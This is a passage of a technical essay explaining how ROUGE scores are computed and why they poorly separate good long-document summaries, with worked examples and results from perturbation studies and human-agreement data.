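# Why ROUGE overlap scores fail to separate capable long-document summarisers

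## What ROUGE computes and how it became the standard

ROUGE (Recall-Oriented Understudy for Gisting Evaluation) is a family of measures for grading machine-written summaries. Each measure counts the words, or runs of words, that a machine's summary shares with a person's summary of the same text, and turns the count into a score. Chin-Yew Lin introduced ROUGE in 2004, and it has been the default standard in research on automatic summarisation ever since.

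A summariser takes a document and returns a shorter text that keeps the main content. An extractive summariser copies sentences from the source, while an abstractive one writes new sentences. Extraction is easier for a program because it only has to rank the sentences and keep the top few. Early systems were mostly extractive (Koh, Ju and colleagues, 2022, *An Empirical Survey on Long Document Summarization*). Copied sentences stay true to the source but often contain padding and fit together badly, whereas abstractive summaries read better but can get facts wrong. Today's language models generally write abstractive summaries.

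Readers want a summary to cover the important content (relevance), make only statements the source supports (factual consistency), and read as a connected text (coherence). A summary can have one of these qualities without the others. SummEval, a widely used collection of news summaries with expert ratings, has a separate 1-to-5 scale for each quality and a fourth for fluency. Because such ratings take a lot of time, researchers looked for a way to have a computer measure how closely a machine's summary (the candidate) resembles one written by a person (the reference summary).

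### Counting shared words

ROUGE-N compares the two texts by their n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive words. ROUGE-1 uses single words (unigrams) and ROUGE-2 uses pairs (bigrams). The program counts the n-grams that occur in both texts. If an n-gram occurs more than once, it counts as often as it occurs in both. Three numbers follow:

- recall = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the reference
- precision = matching n-grams ÷ n-grams in the candidate
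- F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Recall is the share of the reference that appears in the candidate, and precision is the share of the candidate that appears in the reference. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high. Most papers now report F1, usually on a scale from 0 to 100.

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed, rather than matching runs of a fixed length. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the reference, and precision is its length divided by the length of the candidate.

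Suppose the reference is "the council approved the new budget on Monday", eight words, and the candidate is "on Monday the council passed the budget", seven words. Six words match: "on", "Monday", "council", "budget" and both occurrences of "the". Of the bigrams, only "the council" and "on Monday" match. The longest common subsequence is "the council … the … budget", four words long.

| Measure | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
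|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 6 | 6/8 = 75.0 | 6/7 = 85.7 | 80.0 |
| ROUGE-2 | 2 | 2/7 = 28.6 | 2/6 = 33.3 | 30.8 |
| ROUGE-L | 4 | 4/8 = 50.0 | 4/7 = 57.1 | 53.3 |

The two sentences mean nearly the same thing, yet the scores range from 31 to 80. If the candidate had used "approved" instead of "passed", it would have gained one matching unigram and two matching bigrams, so a single synonym lowers ROUGE-2 more than ROUGE-1. The calculation uses neither the meaning of the words nor the document that both sentences summarise.

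ROUGE can combine several references for the same text in more than one way. Lin's original formula adds up the matches over all references and divides by the total number of n-grams in them, so a word that three reference writers chose counts more than a word that only one chose. According to *References Matter* (2025), a study of how scores depend on the choice of reference, the usual practice is to take the maximum or mean score across the references. With a single reference, all three methods give the same result.

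The package also contains ROUGE-W, which gives extra weight to consecutive matches, and ROUGE-S, which counts pairs of words in the same order with any gap between them. Papers on long-document summarisation seldom report either.

### Two versions of ROUGE-L

ROUGE-L has one definition for a single sentence but two for a summary of several sentences, and papers do not always make clear which one they used.

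The first version treats each summary as one long string and finds the longest sequence common to both. The second splits both texts into sentences and compares each reference sentence with every candidate sentence. It marks the words in the reference sentence that belong to any of the common sequences it finds, then adds up the marked words over all reference sentences. This total replaces the sequence length in recall and precision. Software packages often call this version ROUGE-Lsum, as Maxim AI's documentation does.

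ROUGE-L can treat a summary as a single string or split it into sentences, and the two versions give different scores when sentences change order. Suppose the reference is "The council approved the budget. Schools gain most." and the candidate has the same two sentences reversed. As single strings, the texts share at most five of their eight words in the same order, so ROUGE-L is 62.5. With the sentences split, both reference sentences match in full and the score is 100. The gap can be large for a summary of several hundred words, because the single-string version counts only words that match in one order from beginning to end. A ROUGE-L of 20 in one paper and 40 in another may therefore come from summaries of similar quality. Software settings such as stemming also affect the score.

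### The shared tasks behind ROUGE

Lin built and tested ROUGE on data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a yearly contest sponsored by the US standards agency NIST, in which research groups ran their summarisers on the same news texts. In 2001 and 2002, one task was to summarise a single article in 100 words. The task that replaced it in 2003 was to write a headline of about ten words. Other tasks were to write one summary of a set of articles on a subject such as Hurricane Andrew or mad cow disease, at lengths from 10 to 400 words. NIST's assessors wrote three reference summaries per text in 2001, two in 2002 and four in 2003.

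The assessors also scored the entries by hand. Each assessor compared a system's summary with a reference they had written themselves, taking the reference one unit (a sentence or clause-sized piece) at a time. For each unit, the assessor marked the parts of the system's summary that shared its content and estimated how completely they expressed it, from 0 to 1. *Looking for a Few Good Metrics* (Lin, 2004) defines the resulting score, mean coverage, as the number of marked units times their completeness, divided by the total number of units in the reference.

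Lin estimated that judging content coverage and a few points of linguistic quality by hand would take over 3,000 hours for an evaluation on DUC's scale. The judgments were also sometimes inconsistent. When assessors judged the same pair of summaries more than once, they agreed with themselves in about 82% of judgments on the single-document task and about 92% on the multi-document task. Machine translation researchers had already addressed the same problem with BLEU, which counts the n-grams a translation shares with a human one, and Lin and a colleague, Eduard Hovy, adapted the idea to summaries.

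Mean coverage is a kind of recall in which a person judges how much of one reference summary a system reproduced. Agreement between ROUGE and mean coverage is therefore evidence that word overlap can stand in for human judgment of shared content. This agreement does not show whether ROUGE tracks coherence or factual consistency, and Lin explicitly excluded the assessors' ratings of writing quality from the study.

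### Testing a metric against people

To test a metric, researchers score the same summaries with both the metric and human judges, then measure how well the two sets of scores agree. System-level correlation, which matters for ranking systems in a results table, compares the systems' average metric scores over all documents with their average human scores. Summary-level correlation, which matters for judging which of two summaries of a particular report is better, compares scores for individual summaries. Researchers typically compute it by correlating the metric and human scores across the systems' summaries of one document, then averaging the correlations over documents.

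The agreement itself needs a number, and two are common. Pearson's r measures how closely the points lie to a straight line when one plots one score against the other. For metric scores x and human scores y with means x̄ and ȳ,

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) ÷ √( Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)² ).

Kendall's tau measures how closely a metric and human judges agree on the order of systems, regardless of the size of the differences between them. It is the number of pairs of systems that the metric and the judges put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. It ranges from −1 to 1. Full agreement gives 1, and two unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

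Four invented systems show how far apart the two numbers can be.

| System | Human rating (1–5) | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.6 | 39 |
| B | 4.5 | 40 |
| C | 4.4 | 41 |
| D | 2.0 | 25 |

Four systems make six pairs. The judges and ROUGE both rank A, B and C above D, so three pairs are in the same order. The other three pairs, A against B, A against C and B against C, are in opposite order, so tau is (3 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0. Pearson's r for the same table is 0.98, even though ROUGE reverses the order of the three good systems, because one bad system far from the rest on both scales is enough to bring the points close to a line. If ROUGE had swapped only A and B, tau would have been (5 − 1) ÷ 6 = 0.67.

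Tau is also unreliable when only a few systems are compared. Four systems can be ranked in 24 orders, and four of those orders give a tau of 0.67 or more, so a metric that ranked the systems at random would do that well one time in six. For this reason, *References Matter* reports no system-level correlation for its one dataset with human ratings for only four language models.

### What the DUC data showed

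Lin used Pearson's r to correlate each system's average ROUGE score with its average mean coverage. The figures below are for unaltered text and all available references. The scores measure recall, since ROUGE did not yet compute precision.

| DUC task | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001, one article, 100 words | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| 2002, one article, 100 words | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
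| 2003, one article, 10 words | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 2001, several articles, 100 words | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.56 |
| 2002, several articles, 100 words | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.65 |
| 2003, several articles, 100 words | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.53 |

For summaries of single articles these are very good results, and they explain why the field adopted ROUGE so quickly. The results for summaries of several articles are much more uneven, and Lin concluded that ROUGE-L did not work well there. Removing common words such as "the" and "of" before counting sometimes helped a great deal. On the 2001 multi-article task, it raised ROUGE-1's correlation from 0.53 to 0.87. ROUGE also did better on longer summaries than on short ones. At 200 and 400 words, ROUGE-2's correlation with mean coverage was between 0.84 and 0.94, which supports using ROUGE on longer texts.

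Lin suspected that the weak results came mainly from too few documents. The multi-article tasks mostly had about 30 sets of articles each, while the single-article tasks had 149 articles in 2001 and 295 in 2002. To check, Lin recomputed the correlations on samples of different sizes from the 2001 single-article data. With one reference per article, ROUGE-1 correlated with mean coverage at 0.02 when the sample was a single article, at 0.33 with 11 articles, at 0.74 with 66 and at 0.83 with 136. The 0.02 is in effect a summary-level correlation. ROUGE earned its reputation as a measure of averages over many texts, and even in its best-known validation its scores gave almost no indication of which system had summarised a given article best.

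A second limit is that the summarisers of the DUC years were mostly extractive. They copied sentences from the articles, so they rarely lost points for paraphrasing. The table also doesn't show how well ROUGE ranked the best systems against each other, because Pearson's r across all the systems can be high even when ROUGE ranks the best ones poorly, as the invented example shows.

### From news to long documents

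Other researchers adopted ROUGE because its scores correlated with human judgements on DUC data and because it was convenient. Cohan and Goharian (2016), in *Revisiting Summarization Evaluation for Scientific Articles*, point out that the toolkit was free, fast and ready to run. They also note that the evidence for ROUGE came from the news texts of DUC 2001 to 2003, and that almost everyone kept using it without testing it again when summarisation moved on to scientific papers, social media and answers to questions.

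The formula changed as well. Recall was a reasonable choice at DUC because every system wrote to the same length, so none could gain by writing more. Without a length limit, a summary can match more of the reference just by being longer, so later versions of the toolkit added precision. Cohan and Goharian found that nobody had reported a new validation when this happened. Today's results tables report F1, which sensibly corrects for length but is not the measure Lin tested.

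Applying ROUGE to long documents took it even further from its original use. The definition of "long" has changed with the technology. Koh and colleagues set the threshold at an average of about 3,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), because the standard models of 2022 could read at most 1,024. Their counts for two news datasets and three long-document datasets are as follows.

| Dataset | Texts | Average source, tokens | Average reference, tokens |
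|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | news | 438 | 24 |
| CNN/DailyMail | news | 774 | 55 |
| PubMed | biomedical papers | 3,143 | 208 |
| arXiv | scientific papers | 6,446 | 242 |
| GovReport | reports of US government auditors | 9,409 | 607 |

Three more datasets recur in this literature. QMSum consists of meeting transcripts, each with questions that a summary should answer. BookSum has summaries of chapters and whole books. ∞Bench, which tests language models on very long inputs, includes a task of summarising novels of more than 100,000 tokens. Summaries on all of these datasets are normally scored against one reference, whereas DUC had two to four. SQuALITY, a collection of short stories with several references for each question, is one of the few exceptions.

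A single reference is a less adequate basis for judging a summary of a 9,000-token report than one of a 400-token news item. A long document contains more that a writer could reasonably include, and the summary does not grow in proportion: the average arXiv paper is about 41 times as long as its reference. The quality of the references also varies. For arXiv and PubMed, they are the papers' own abstracts, which programs collected in bulk from the web. When Koh and colleagues had people read 743 of the arXiv references, they found noise such as missing text or broken sentences in more than 60%. Most of it was minor, but in more than 15% of the references at least half of the summary was faulty. Outside quantitative biology, the abstracts also left out the limitations of the research, since authors write abstracts partly to attract readers. A candidate summary that includes a sentence on those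 limitations therefore lowers its precision.

### ROUGE today

ROUGE is still the standard measure. *References Matter* surveyed recent summarisation papers from three language technology conferences and found ROUGE in 79% of them. The next most common reference-based measure, BERTScore, which compares words by numerical representations of their meaning, appeared in 44%.

Papers from 2026 still report ROUGE. In *A Stepwise Questioning Expert-Editor Multi-Agent Framework for Long-Document Summarization*, Shen and Guo (2026) test a method in which several copies of a language model question and revise a summary, and report ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L on 300 sampled papers from arXiv and PubMed. When they simply asked each model for a summary, ROUGE-1 on arXiv was 32.2 for Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, 33.5 for Llama 3.1 with 70 billion, and 36.2 for DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model.

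*ReSUM* (Sonali, Varshney and Ekbal, 2026) uses the same three measures on QMSum and SQuALITY to evaluate a system that splits the work between a planner, a retriever, a writer and a critic. ROUGE and the human ratings agree where the differences are large. Three annotators gave zero-shot summaries (from a model without examples or extra training) an average of 1.65 out of 5 and the full system's summaries 4.43, while ROUGE-1 on QMSum rose from between 17 and 31, depending on the model, to 38. In the zero-shot results on SQuALITY, however, Llama 3 (3 billion parameters), Gemma 3 (4 billion) and Qwen 3 (4 billion) all score 32 on ROUGE-1 and are within one point of each other on ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The annotators did not rate these three models against each other, so the tie may mean that they summarise stories equally well, or that their summaries differ in ways that word overlap does not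 measure.

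## What the formula ignores, and tests with altered summaries

ROUGE-1 depends only on the number of matching words and the lengths of the texts, so a change to a summary that preserves both cannot affect the score, however much it alters the meaning. Researchers have tested the effects of other changes by deliberately damaging summaries and measuring how much the score moved.

### A false sentence and a true one

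If the reference is "the agency cut the budget before the audit", the candidate "the agency cut the budget after the audit" is false, although it changes only one word. Another candidate, "funding was reduced by the department ahead of the review", is a true paraphrase.

The false candidate shares seven of its eight words with the reference, in the same order. It shares five of its seven bigrams, because the change breaks only "budget before" and "before the". The true candidate has ten words, and only its two occurrences of "the" match.

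| Candidate | Measure | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | ROUGE-1 | 7 | 7/8 = 87.5 | 7/8 = 87.5 | 87.5 |
| False | ROUGE-2 | 5 | 5/7 = 71.4 | 5/7 = 71.4 | 71.4 |
| False | ROUGE-L | 7 | 7/8 = 87.5 | 7/8 = 87.5 | 87.5 |
| True | ROUGE-1 | 2 | 2/8 = 25.0 | 2/10 = 20.0 | 22.2 |
| True | ROUGE-2 | 0 | 0/7 = 0 | 0/9 = 0 | 0 |
| True | ROUGE-L | 2 | 2/8 = 25.0 | 2/10 = 20.0 | 22.2 |

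Removing common words before counting helped ROUGE on some of the DUC tasks, but it makes the problem worse here. Many lists of common words include "before" and "after", and with such a list the false sentence scores 100 and the true one 0.

The example is extreme. A real paraphrase of an auditor's report would keep most of the names, figures and technical terms, and would score well above 22. But the reason for the result holds for texts of any length: every word counts the same, whether or not the truth of the sentence depends on it. This is easier to see if one simplifies the formula. With M matching words, m words in the reference and n in the candidate, F1 comes to

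F1 = 2M ÷ (m + n).

Changing one word of the candidate therefore lowers ROUGE-1 by at most 2 ÷ (m + n). That is 12.5 points in the eight-word example, but only 0.16 points when the candidate and reference have 607 tokens each, the average length of a GovReport reference. ROUGE-2 falls by at most twice as much, since one word belongs to two bigrams. Reversing ten findings in a summary of that length, by changing one word for each, would lower ROUGE-1 by at most 1.6 points. For comparison, the two Llama 3.1 models that Shen and Guo tested on arXiv were 1.3 points apart, though one was almost nine times the size of the other.

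ROUGE-L offers some protection against reversed roles within a sentence. Lin's *ROUGE* compares two candidates for the reference "police killed the gunman". The candidates "police kill the gunman" and "the gunman kill police" each share one bigram with the reference, so they tie on ROUGE-2. ROUGE-L is 75 for the first and 50 for the second, because only the first keeps "police" ahead of "the gunman". ROUGE-L has no such advantage when "before" is replaced with "after", because the other words stay in the same order.

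### Statements the reference does not contain

The ROUGE calculation does not use the source document, so the score cannot separate supported statements from invented ones. Suppose a candidate and a reference have 200 words each, 80 of which match, for a ROUGE-1 of 40.0. If the summariser adds a 20-word sentence in which five words match previously unmatched words in the reference, the score rises to 2 × 85 ÷ 420, or 40.5. The increase is the same whether the sentence reports a finding from the source that the reference omits or one that the summariser made up. If the reference contains an error, a candidate that repeats the error scores higher than one that corrects it.

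Any single reference summary of a long document omits a great deal. A candidate summary may have low ROUGE precision because it chose other content, worded the same content differently or invented things, and the score doesn't distinguish between these causes.

### How length moves the score

In the example above, adding a 20-word sentence raised the score even though only five of its words matched the reference. Under the simplified formula, adding text raises F1 whenever the share of new words that match is greater than half the current F1. At a ROUGE-1 of 40, more than one new word in five must match. A good part of those matches can come from copies of "the", "of" and "and" in the reference that the summary hasn't already matched.

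A summariser normally puts its best material first, so later sentences match the reference less often. In an invented example with a 200-word reference, the first hundred words of the candidate contain 45 matches, the second hundred 35, the third 25 and the fourth 15.

| Candidate length | Matches | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 words | 45 | 22.5 | 45.0 | 30.0 |
| 200 words | 80 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
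| 300 words | 105 | 52.5 | 35.0 | 42.0 |
| 400 words | 120 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 40.0 |

The F1 score rises quickly as the candidate gets longer, peaks when the candidate is 1.5 times as long as the reference, and then falls slowly. F1 therefore penalises excess length only mildly, and only beyond that point.

Sun, Shapira and colleagues (2019), in *How to Compare Summarizers without Target Length?*, found the same pattern in real data. They tested three simple extractive methods on CNN/DailyMail news articles, with summaries of 50 to 300 words: taking the article's opening sentences, picking sentences at random, and TextRank, which picks sentences that resemble many others. They also tested a neural summariser over a shorter range of lengths. As summaries got longer, recall rose and precision fell. F1 rose steeply at first and then declined gradually, and above 100 words no method scored higher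 than it had with shorter summaries.

Most systems of the time wrote fewer than 100 words, a range in which ROUGE scores rise steeply with length. Sun and colleagues compared 16 systems and baselines whose summaries averaged between 43 and 85 words. Over that range, the ROUGE-1 score of random sentences rose from 24.5 to 29.6 through length alone. To correct for this, they divided each system's score by the score of random sentences of the same average length. The first three sentences of the article, a baseline that many neural systems had failed to beat, dropped from fourth place to eleventh. A system that extracted sentences and then compressed them to 43 words on average rose from joint thirteenth to third. Length did not fully explain the rankings, since the two best systems on plain ROUGE-1 were still the best two after the correction.

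The higher ROUGE scores of longer summaries are partly justified, because longer summaries contain more content. In a small test by Sun and colleagues, crowd workers rated how well the opening sentences of articles, cut at 50, 70, 90 and 110 words, captured the key points. The average rating rose from 4.13 to 5.22 out of 7 as the length increased. But a higher ROUGE score doesn't show whether a system has become better at choosing content or has just written more of it.

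With long documents, the same formula also gives short summaries low scores. A summary of n words scored against a longer reference of m words can reach an F1 of at most 2n ÷ (m + n), and only if every word matches. Against a 607-word reference, a 150-word summary can score at most 39.6 on ROUGE-1 and a 300-word summary at most 66.2. A prompt that asks a language model for one short paragraph therefore sets a low maximum score.

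Padding a summary can raise or lower its score, depending on the starting score. Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, took 50 documents from each of four scientific datasets, including arXiv and PubMed, and had a language model expand the human-written summaries in steps without adding information. The overlap scores fell at every step. However, a reference compared with itself starts at 100, where more than half of any added words would have to match to keep the score up. For a candidate that starts at 40, padding with common words can just as easily raise the score.

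### Sentence order

Shuffling the sentences of a summary leaves ROUGE-1 and the sentence-split ROUGE-L unchanged. ROUGE-2 can change only through word pairs that span two sentences. A summary of 35 sentences and 600 words has 34 such pairs out of 599, and most of them would not have matched the reference anyway.

Kwon and Lee (2025), in *OrderSum*, tested whether ROUGE detects changes in sentence order. They took a three-sentence summary of a news story about a plane struck by lightning, put the sentences in all six possible orders, and scored each version against the others. On a scale from 0 to 1, ROUGE-1 and the sentence-split ROUGE-L were 1.0 for every pair, and ROUGE-2 was between 0.972 and 0.986, a loss of one or two word pairs out of about seventy. Only the single-string ROUGE-L dropped clearly. According to Kwon and Lee, earlier studies mostly used a software package, pyrouge, that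 computes only the sentence-split version, so a large share of published ROUGE-L scores don't reflect sentence order.

Reordering a summary's sentences can change its meaning without changing its ROUGE-1 score. In an invented example from the same paper, a summary reports that a new cancer treatment is precise, then that it is still in animal testing, and then that "despite this" investors put in a great deal of money. If the last two sentences are swapped, the investment seems to come despite the treatment's precision rather than despite the lack of human trials.

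For long summaries, the best evidence comes from Goyal, Li and Durrett (2022), whose paper *SNaC* studies coherence errors in summaries of books and films. They took summaries of whole books, each about 35 sentences long and written by a 175-billion-parameter version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and damaged them in three ways. For comparison, they also scored a second human-written summary of each book.

| Summary | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
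|---|---|---|---|
| Machine summary as written | 41.9 | 11.0 | 17.1 |
| All sentences shuffled | 41.9 | 11.0 | 15.6 |
| Half of the sentences repeated | 44.7 | 10.6 | 17.2 |
| Names and common word pairs only | 42.8 | 10.1 | 16.3 |
| Second human summary | 45.8 | 12.5 | 17.9 |

Goyal and colleagues conclude that shuffling does not hurt ROUGE. That is right for ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2, but ROUGE-L fell by 1.5 points. This must be the version of ROUGE-L that treats the summary as a single string, since shuffling could not have changed the other version's score. The drop is small given that shuffling scrambled a 35-sentence plot, but it is almost twice the 0.8-point gap between the intact machine summary and the second human one.

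Switching to the single-string version would not solve the problem, because it measures agreement with the order of one particular reference. A 600-word reference might have 300 words of findings followed by 300 words of recommendations. A candidate with the same sentences but the recommendations first would read well, and some readers would prefer it. Its longest common sequence with the reference covers only one half, plus a few chance matches, so its ROUGE-L is not much above 50. Swapping two neighbouring 20-word sentences in the middle of an argument can put a conclusion before its premise, but it removes at most 20 words from the longest common sequence, so ROUGE-L stays at 96.7 or higher. The harmless change lowers the score far more than the harmful one because the drop depends on how many words move out of sequence.

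### Repetition, word lists and unrelated sentences

A second kind of damage to the book summaries, repeating a random half of the sentences, raised ROUGE-1 from 41.9 to 44.7, nearly to the level of the human summary. A repeated "Manette" adds nothing to the score if the summary has already matched every mention of the name in the reference, but a repeated "her", "and" or "the" may still match. By the rule for added text, a ROUGE-1 of 42 rises if a little over a fifth of the repeated words produce new matches, and the averages in the table imply that roughly a quarter or more did. Repeated bigrams produce new matches less often, and ROUGE-2 fell slightly.

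For the third kind of damage, Goyal and colleagues replaced each summary with a list of its names and the 200 most frequent word pairs from all the machine summaries, such as "of the" and "that he". These lists tell no story, yet they scored 0.9 points higher than the original summaries on ROUGE-1, 0.9 points lower on ROUGE-2 and 0.8 points lower on ROUGE-L. A system that wasn't built to game ROUGE would not produce such a list, but the result shows that a ROUGE-1 score of 42 can depend very little on what a summary says about the plot.

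ROUGE is better at detecting unrelated text. Cachola and colleagues appended up to five sentences from other documents to a human-written summary, one at a time. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L fell with every added sentence, whereas several newer measures, including some language models acting as judges, did not consistently detect the additions. This counts in ROUGE's favour, but the design guaranteed it, because a reference scored against itself has no unmatched words and any addition can only lower precision. Adding an off-topic sentence from another scientific paper to an ordinary candidate summary may well raise ROUGE-1, because scientific papers share much of their vocabulary.

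The same study reports one result against ROUGE that the formula does not support. When the researchers rebuilt a summary one sentence at a time, ROUGE fell as the text became more complete, with correlations between −0.56 and −0.65. F1 cannot fall this way if the finished text is the reference, because the first k words of an m-word reference score 2k ÷ (m + k) on ROUGE-1, which rises with every word. The decline must come from some other feature of the set-up, and it is not evidence that ROUGE scores fragments higher than complete summaries.

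### Factual errors

In *GO FIGURE*, Gabriel, Celikyilmaz and colleagues (2020) injected factual errors into human-written summaries. They used 500 texts from each of three datasets: XSum, CNN/DailyMail and SAMSum (a collection of written dialogues). A program tried to insert one, two or three errors per summary. Entity errors replaced a name with another of the same type, for example changing an Irish prime minister to a French one, or switched pronouns. The other errors negated a verb or replaced an adjective with its opposite. The scores below compare the unaltered summaries with those at the highest error level.

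| Dataset | Measure | Untouched | Entity errors | Other errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSum | ROUGE-1 | 10.61 | 10.33 | 10.92 |
| XSum | ROUGE-2 | 2.56 | 2.49 | 2.52 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-1 | 14.33 | 13.82 | 14.38 |
| CNN/DailyMail | ROUGE-2 | 8.08 | 7.35 | 7.62 |
| SAMSum | ROUGE-1 | 26.55 | 23.23 | 25.58 |
| SAMSum | ROUGE-2 | 8.24 | 7.32 | 7.36 |

On the two news datasets, ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L rose when the summaries contradicted the article. ROUGE-2 fell in every case. A later paper, *Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026), reports this result as a finding that ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L are often invalid for measuring factuality.

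However, Gabriel and colleagues computed these ROUGE scores by comparing the summaries with the source articles, which is why an unaltered reference scores 10.61 rather than the 100 it would score against itself. The experiment therefore does not show how ordinary ROUGE responds to errors, but it does counter the objection that ROUGE would catch errors if it compared summaries with the source. Negation probably raised the scores because it adds words that are likely to appear somewhere in an article of several hundred words. Changing "bought" to "did not buy", for example, adds "did" and "not".

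The drops are also smaller than one would expect from three errors per summary, because the program often found nothing suitable to change. At the highest level, XSum summaries contained 1.6 entity errors on average. Gabriel and colleagues judged ROUGE-2 a fairly good measure of factuality because it fell steadily as errors accumulated, with correlations of −0.97 to −1.00. But each correlation is calculated from three averages and shows the direction of the change rather than its size. On XSum, a correlation of −0.97 corresponds to a loss of 0.07 points.

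*Agent-as-Judge for Factual Summarization of Long Narratives* (2025) reports a test that uses ROUGE in the normal way. The language model GPT-4o put a factual error into every sentence of the human-written summaries in MENSA, a dataset of film scripts. ROUGE-L and BERTScore decreased only minimally. The researchers had GPT-4o replace as few words as possible because they thought new sentences would have penalised the overlap measures unfairly. That choice is reasonable, but it largely determines the result, since the ROUGE formula ties the drop in score to the number of words replaced.

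To know whether a drop is too small, one needs an idea of how large it should be. Sai, Dixit and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics*, supplied one by asking people. They wrote 34 templates for altering a text, each aimed at a single quality, and applied them to six language tasks, one of which was summarisation. Fifteen computer science graduates judged on a scale from 0 to 10 how seriously each kind of change damaged a text. For every metric and every template, the authors then computed

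deviation = (human score after − human score before) − (metric score after − metric score before),

with all scores between 0 and 1. If people think that a negation takes a summary from 1 to 0.2 while ROUGE-L takes it from 1 to 0.95, the deviation is −0.8 + 0.05 = −0.75. A perfect metric would have a deviation of 0. Among the 25 metrics, which included ROUGE-L, Sai and colleagues found that most did not respond adequately when they reordered a summary's sentences, repeated them or replaced nouns with pronouns. Several metrics built on language models did no better on such changes, despite higher correlations with human ratings.

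The most favourable results for ROUGE come from the longest documents. In *A Comparative Study of Evaluation Metrics for Long-Document Financial Narrative Summarization*, Zmandar, El-Haj and Rayson (2026) worked with annual reports of British companies that average 52,000 tokens. They damaged machine summaries at regular intervals by dropping a word, swapping two neighbouring words, or replacing a word with one predicted by a language model. Depending on the type of damage, the intact version scored strictly higher than the damaged one for 96 to 100% of the summaries with ROUGE-2, 92 to 99% with ROUGE-L, and only 61 to 67% with BERTScore. ROUGE-1 never fell when words were swapped, because it ignores word order, and it failed to fall for 17% of the summaries with dropped words. Dropping a word that has no match in the reference shortens the summary and so raises its precision.

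Two features of this experiment limit how far the result extends. First, it records only whether the score fell, not by how much, so a loss of a hundredth of a point counts as a success. Second, the references are passages taken from the reports themselves, such as the letter to shareholders, and the summariser also copies a passage from the report. When the two passages are the same, almost every bigram matches, so any damage breaks a few matches. The undamaged summaries had an average ROUGE-2 of 37, against 11 for the book summaries. In a freely worded summary, most bigrams match nothing to begin with, so damage to them does not lower the score. Zmandar and colleagues conclude that ROUGE suits extractive summaries better than abstractive ones.

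### Crude damage and real errors

Capable systems do not shuffle their sentences or repeat half of them, so some of these experiments are more useful than others for comparing such systems. If ROUGE fails a crude test because of its formula, it will also fail in subtler cases. For example, if shuffling all 35 sentences leaves the score unchanged, misplacing one sentence will too. Passing a crude test is much weaker evidence that ROUGE can detect the flaws in good summaries, because those flaws are subtler and involve fewer words.

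Annotators for Goyal and colleagues marked about 9,600 passages in 160 machine summaries of books and films. The most common coherence errors were characters who appear without an introduction, references to events that the summary has not mentioned, and abrupt changes of scene. In a summary of *A Tale of Two Cities*, for example, a Mr Lorry explains something to Miss Manette before the reader has learned who he is. Adding "a banker" would fix this, but it would add only two words to a text of more than 500. These summaries date from 2021 and 2022, and today's models probably make such mistakes less often, so the mistakes would affect word overlap even less.

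How well a measure detects shuffling is a poor guide to how well it detects such flaws, even for measures designed to detect them. *How to Find Strong Summary Coherence Measures?* (2022) tested coherence measures on shuffled news summaries and on the expert ratings in SummEval. Some measures recognised shuffled text well but were close to random at rating the coherence of real summaries, and one did well on real summaries but failed to recognise shuffled ones. The drop in single-string ROUGE-L after shuffling is therefore weak evidence that ROUGE-L measures coherence.

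The same gap appears with factual errors. Besides injecting errors, Gabriel and colleagues annotated the mistakes a summarisation model had made in 250 XSum and 250 SAMSum summaries. On the SAMSum dialogues, injected entity errors had lowered ROUGE-1 by more than three points, but its correlation with the level of real error was 0.01. ROUGE-2 had fallen steadily with every kind of injected error, but its correlation with real error was −0.03 on SAMSum and −0.10 on XSum, neither significantly different from zero.

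## How much human summaries of the same text overlap

ROUGE compares a candidate summary with one person's summary of the same document. A good summary's score therefore depends on how often two competent people pick the same content and put it in the same words.

### Why long sources leave more room to differ

People disagree about what matters even in short texts. In *HighRES* (2019), annotators highlighted the important parts of news articles and often chose different ones. *HighRES* attributes this mainly to differences of opinion rather than careless work. In *Artemis* (2020), five judges read each document and each picked up to three sentences for a short summary. On average, only 1.3 sentences per document were picked by three or more judges.

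A longer source gives writers more to choose from. If a news article contains ten points worth reporting and a summary has room for five, two writers choosing at random would share half their points on average. If a report contains a hundred such points and the summary has room for ten, they would share one in ten. Real writers agree more than this because nearly all of them would include a report's main finding. But their agreement on the remaining points still tends to shrink as the summary becomes a smaller fraction of the source.

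That fraction is much smaller for arXiv papers than for news, but this isn't true of all long documents. GovReport references are about a fifteenth of the length of the report, much the same as in CNN/DailyMail. News articles also tend to put the main facts at the top, which leads summary writers to the same sentences, while a story or a meeting transcript has no such opening.

Human summaries also differ in wording. Someone who condenses ten pages into one sentence usually can't borrow a sentence from the source, because no single sentence there covers all ten pages. They have to choose their own general terms, and another writer will choose different ones. Two good summaries may therefore share little beyond names and everyday words.

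### Four answers to the same question

In *SQuALITY*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2022) measured how much human summaries of the same long text overlap. They hired 11 freelancers and seven undergraduates to read 100 science fiction stories of about 5,200 tokens each and answer five questions about each story. One question always asked for the plot, and one of the writers made up the other four. Four people answered each question, producing 2,000 summaries that averaged 237 tokens. The writers then ranked each other's answers, and the freelancers earned bonuses for ranking well. These summaries should agree more than two general summaries would, because the writers worked carefully, had read the whole story, and were answering questions that narrowed the choice of content.

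One question asks what the CPA, an agency in one of the stories, is and does. All four answers explain that it prevents crime instead of punishing it and subjects offenders to treatment, but only one mentions the amateur detectives who follow criminals around, and only two mention identity cards. Two report that women learn to defend themselves, but one writes "self-defense" and the other "judo and jujitsu", so they share hardly any words in describing the same fact.

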